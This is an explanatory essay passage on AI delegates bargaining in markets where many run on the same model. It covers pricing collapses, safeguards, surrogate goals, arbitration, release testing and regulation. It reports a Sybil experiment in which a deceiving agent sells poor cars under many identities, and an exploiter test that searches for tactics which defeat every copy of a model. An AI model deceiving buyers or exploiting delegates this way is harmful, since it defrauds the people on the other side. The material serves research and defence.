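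A product could make delegates more varied by asking each principal for a walk-away price, a deadline and an amount above which the delegate must seek approval. Instructions about patience can also change how a delegate bargains, though usually less than switching models would. These settings add variety only if people change the defaults, and they depend on the delegate having some information about its principal. A lack of such information was the main problem in Anthropic's Project Swap, so asking a few more questions at the start may help more than a tougher tone.

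### Stabilizing Firms and Skeptical Guardians

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested safeguards against two market-wide failures. For the first, five firms running on one model sold the same product for a simulated year. Each firm set its price every day, and customers bought from the cheapest firm they could see. The firms didn't haggle, but a shared habit of undercutting rivals resembles a soft lean among sellers.

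In markets where each customer compared three firms and only the model differed, 87% of firms running on Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, compared with 67% of those running on GPT 5.4 and none of those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers then told some firms, called Stabilizing Firms, never to sell below cost or follow competitors' price cuts, and had them review their most successful past decisions. When each customer saw only one firm, having three Stabilizing Firms out of five kept bankruptcies between 13% and 20%. When customers compared three firms, the same mix left more than 80% bankrupt with Gemini and GPT, and Gemini's rate fell to 7% only when all five were Stabilizing Firms. When customers compared all five firms, more than 65% went bankrupt with every model, even when all five were Stabilizing Firms.

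Each rate comes from only three runs, or 15 firms, so small differences mean little. Still, the safeguard clearly failed when competition was strongest.

It can also raise prices for buyers, because a seller that refuses to follow prices down is bargaining harder. In the stable markets, prices were 1.45 to 2.69 times the cost of the product. That was better for customers than the collapse, after which surviving Gemini and GPT firms charged around three and a half times the cost. But if a vendor gave this instruction to all its sellers in a market that was already stable, customers could pay more for no benefit.

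The second failure was a Sybil attack, in which one seller deceives buyers by using many names. Twelve seller identities offered used cars to twelve buyers, and a single deceiver controlled three, six or nine of the seller identities. It advertised poor cars as better ones, in a different writing style for each identity. After each purchase, the buyer could vote the seller up or down, and a seller's rating was the share of its last ten votes that were positive. When an identity's rating fell below 0.3, the deceiver replaced it with a new one that started at 0.8.

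The deceiver took less than 5% of sales revenue with three false identities and 10% to 17% with nine, depending on the buyers' model. With nine, the number of bids also fell from about ten per round to six. Some of that drop was sensible, since only three honest sellers remained. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings while the false identities' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but ordinary buyers didn't use this difference consistently.

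Skeptical Guardians are buyers told to compare the price, the description and the seller's rating, and to look for patterns across listings. When half the identities were false, they cut the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30%, and buyers went, on average, from large losses to roughly breaking even. The extra suspicion had little effect on the amount of trade, which is encouraging, but the researchers reported this comparison only for Gemini.

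Karten and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model for both markets, making conditions harder as it improved. In the pricing market, the trained sellers also helped their competitors, raising the survival rate of ordinary firms trading alongside them from 0% to 68%. Training did less for buyers, whose detection of false identities rose from 88% to 92%. The trained buyer bought from honest sellers only 17% to 33% of the time. It may have been too cautious, but a limit of one purchase per round also lowered this figure. The other agents in training were fixed copies of the original model, so the results don't show how the trained model would do against an outlier that kept changing its tactics.

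A marketplace can also charge for new identities. Suppose a tactic gains $5 per deal and each false identity lasts for ten deals before its rating collapses. A $50 registration fee would cancel the gain. An honest seller pays the fee once and spreads it over hundreds of sales, and no delegate has to become more suspicious. The fee would still discourage people who only want to sell one keyboard, so a refundable deposit might be better.

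### Redirecting threats

Some failed negotiations do more damage than losing the surplus, because one side carries out a threat. A surrogate goal limits that damage by giving a delegate something else to care about, which others can threaten without hurting its principal.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice demands that Bob leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business if he refuses. Suppose Bob has told his delegate to treat it as just as bad as the advertisements if Alice burns $100 of her own money. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same and be just as likely to work. If the delegate refuses and she carries out that threat, Bob loses nothing.

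Alice has to believe that the delegate treats the two threats alike. A widely used model may have an advantage, since anyone could rent a copy and check. She also needs a reason to switch away from the harmful threat, because both threats are equally good for her. One option is to make the delegate slightly less willing to give in to the harmful threat, but this changes how it responds to people who have never heard of surrogate goals.

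Oesterheld and colleagues tested the idea on 101 scenarios. Each had an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. They compared several ways of making models respond to the first two alike:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- A three-step method used separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, rewrite it as the ordinary threat, and answer the rewritten version. A variant used a model specially trained for the rewriting.
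- Fine-tuning trained the model to give the same response to both threats.

Fine-tuning matched the responses most closely, the three-step method was just behind, and the simple prompt was far worse. The researchers also tested 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, so the model should have behaved as usual. The three-step method changed the model's behaviour by at most 1% to 5%, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9%. The researchers therefore favour the three-step method overall.

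The delegates ran on old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and could only give in or refuse. The results show that the idea can work in simple cases, but real threats are often harder to translate. For example, a victim might respond to hostile advertisements by running its own, but there is no obvious equivalent response to burning money.

In principle, a delegate with a surrogate goal gives in as often as before, so the goal makes it neither softer nor harder. A surrogate goal also doesn't help with ordinary impasse, since two sides that fail to agree still lose their surplus. In the preliminary tests, however, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones until the researchers told them not to. An outlier could exploit this soft lean even if it had no way to cause harm.

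### Arbitration and auctions

When two delegates can't agree, a marketplace could send them to an arbitrator, who sets the terms. This reduces losses from impasse, but it also makes hard bargaining less risky.

In the earlier example with a surplus of 100, two soft delegates get 50 each, and a hard delegate takes 80 from a soft one. Suppose an arbitrator now splits the surplus evenly whenever two hard delegates meet, at a cost of k to each side in fees and delay. They get 50 − k each, where they previously got nothing. If p is the share of delegates that are hard, then:

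average advantage of being hard = 30 − k × p

When principals choose their own delegates, hardness spreads until this advantage disappears or every delegate is hard.

| Cost of arbitration to each side | Share of delegates that end up hard | Surplus lost per negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| No arbitration available | 60% | 36 |
| 40 | 75% | 45 |
| 30 | 100% | 60 |
| 18 | 100% | 36 |
| 5 | 100% | 10 |

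Expensive arbitration is worse than none, because it leads more principals to choose hard delegates, and they then have to pay for arbitration. It reduces the total loss only if it costs each side less than 18. The case for it is much stronger when a vendor's update has already made every delegate hard. Without arbitration, such a market loses the full 100 per negotiation, so even arbitration that costs each side 40 would save 20.

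An arbitrator also wouldn't know the true surplus. If a seller asked for 92, a buyer offered 68, and the arbitrator split the difference, the price would be 80, but the seller could raise it to 90 by asking for 112. Final-offer arbitration, which Major League Baseball uses for salaries, discourages this by making the arbitrator choose one of the two offers, so an extreme demand is likely to lose.

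The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* lists authority, contract formation and dispute resolution among the legal questions raised by deals between agents. Those questions are mostly about contracts that agents have made, whereas an impasse leaves no contract to argue over. To use arbitration for impasses, a marketplace would therefore need both sides to accept it before they start bargaining.

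Auctions could also replace haggling. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers them as a way for AI agents to divide resources fairly. With sealed bids, a soft delegate has no conversation in which to reveal its budget or yield to pressure. But in Erdogan and colleagues' auctions, nearly all the models demanded too much once they knew everyone's values, so an auction meant to protect soft delegates should keep those values private.

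Tomašev and colleagues also distinguish agent markets by their permeability, or how closely they connect to the human economy. A less permeable market, perhaps one with a cap on total spending, would contain either error but would also block some useful trade.

### Testing and releasing a model

A vendor can find many leans before release by having the new model bargain with three kinds of opponent.

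| Opponent | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|
| Copies of the model | Impasse, and a lean toward buyers or sellers |
| Rival models | Softness or hardness in each role |
| An exploiter with time and money to search | Tactics that would work on every copy |

The first two tests require relatively few negotiations. If the results of single deals have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 400 negotiations in each role are enough to estimate a lean to within 2 points either way. If copies reach a deal in all of 300 negotiations where one is possible, their true failure rate under those conditions is probably below 1%. A model that passes one test still needs the others, because two soft copies will agree every time despite their lean.

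The exploiter's test is less conclusive, especially when it finds no weakness, because an outlier may search for longer or have a better idea. If a vendor's testers discover a reliable tactic for $5,000, an outlier can probably do so too, and in the earlier illustration an attack at that cost became profitable once the model had 1% of the market.

The vendor should also repeat the tests in simulated markets where its model runs 10%, 50% and 90% of the delegates. Anthropic warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into bad outcomes for everyone, and a test with only two agents could miss this.

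Staggered updates limit the damage from whatever the tests miss. In the earlier example, one vendor's soft model runs 90% of delegates, and the rest are hard. If the vendor makes its model hard for everyone at once, the lost surplus per negotiation rises from 1 to 100. If it updates a tenth of its users each week, the loss is 3.6 in the first week and 7.8 in the second. A vendor that watched the average result for all its users would have two weeks of warning, with a small fraction of the loss from updating everyone at once.

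But a staggered release also delays good changes. If the update fixes a weakness that outliers are exploiting, releasing it over ten weeks gives them the equivalent of about four and a half extra weeks with every user. It therefore makes sense to slowly release changes that make a model tougher, and to quickly release narrow repairs to a known weakness. A repair that works by making the model generally suspicious should also be released slowly.

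### What the authorities have said

Financial authorities were worried about shared models before consumers had bargaining agents. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. It also warned that AI-based trading could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike, making a crisis worse. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI adoption and lacked good data. Good data is also lacking for bargaining, where nobody publishes the share of negotiations that runs on each model.

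Competition authorities have focused on shared data. In November 2025 the US Department of Justice proposed a settlement with RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. The settlement would stop the software from using rivals' current confidential data to set rents. A remedy like this probably wouldn't cover a shared bargaining lean, because two delegates running the same model can demand the same price without exchanging data. Authorities might pay more attention if a vendor instructed all its sellers to hold their prices.

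### One correction for every delegate

Monoculture makes failures easier to correct, because one fix can reach every delegate. If ten vendors' models share a weakness, ten teams have to learn about it, fix it and test the fix.

The advantage is easy to overstate. If each vendor takes two weeks on average to release a fix, with the time varying at random, the average delegate waits two weeks whether there is one vendor or ten. The last fix takes longer to arrive when there are more vendors. With ten, it takes nearly six weeks on average if their release times are independent and follow an exponential distribution (a standard model of waiting times). Outliers could spend those weeks moving from one unrepaired model to another.

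A dominant vendor may also detect a fault sooner, since it receives all the complaints and can compare millions of deals. It can afford more testing for each model too. These benefits depend on the vendor looking for the fault and wanting to correct it, and a mistaken correction reaches every delegate as fast as a good one. A monoculture is probably safest for principals when they can return to the previous model while the vendor investigates.

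### Who should choose the lean

A vendor can't avoid choosing a default, because a model has to bargain somehow when its instructions leave the matter open. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers get good terms for a client while respecting a fair outcome. The newspaper's information came from two people with knowledge of the matter, according to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026). Anthropic declined to comment, according to 凤凰网科技, so the reports are evidence of what the company was considering, not of any decision.

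According to the same account, Anthropic is studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other, including how often an agent should consult its user. The company has also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. In a case like the Facebook Marketplace sale, such a document would help show whether the seller had authorised the agent to accept low offers. It could also let users choose how hard their agents bargain.

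Lawyers are a useful but incomplete model for AI delegates. A lawyer normally represents one side, and professional rules generally restrict acting for both sides of the same negotiation. But an AI vendor with most of a market will routinely have customers on both sides. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, imagines a buyer's agent and a seller's agent haggling over a second-hand bicycle. If Claude represents both the buyer and the seller, Anthropic can't use advice about loyalty to the client to decide which of them should get the better price.

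Whether a vendor has an interest in making its model hard depends on its market share. Suppose a vendor with market share m decides for all its users, and all other delegates are soft. With the payoffs used above and no arbitration, the vendor's users average 50 if its model is soft and 80 × (1 − m) if it is hard. A hard model therefore benefits them as a group only when the vendor's share is below 37.5%. A larger vendor that cared about its users' average result would choose a soft model without regulation. It may still feel pressure to make the model harder, because each customer could do better by moving to a hard rival.

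Hard bargaining can spread if principals alone decide how hard their delegates bargain, but leaving that decision to the vendor gives one company influence over the terms of other people's deals. Principals could reasonably set their own limits and priorities, while the vendor supplies a default that treats buyers and sellers alike and concedes enough for copies of the model to reach agreement with each other. Marketplaces could handle the problems that neither can, such as false identities and deadlocks.

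Principals need to know how a model bargains by default to choose sensibly. Vendors could publish each model's average share of the surplus as a buyer and as a seller, how often it reaches an impasse with copies of itself, and how often it accepts a deal worse than its principal's reservation value. Publishing the tactics that defeat a model would help outliers more than principals, so vendors should share those results only with their engineers and perhaps a regulator.
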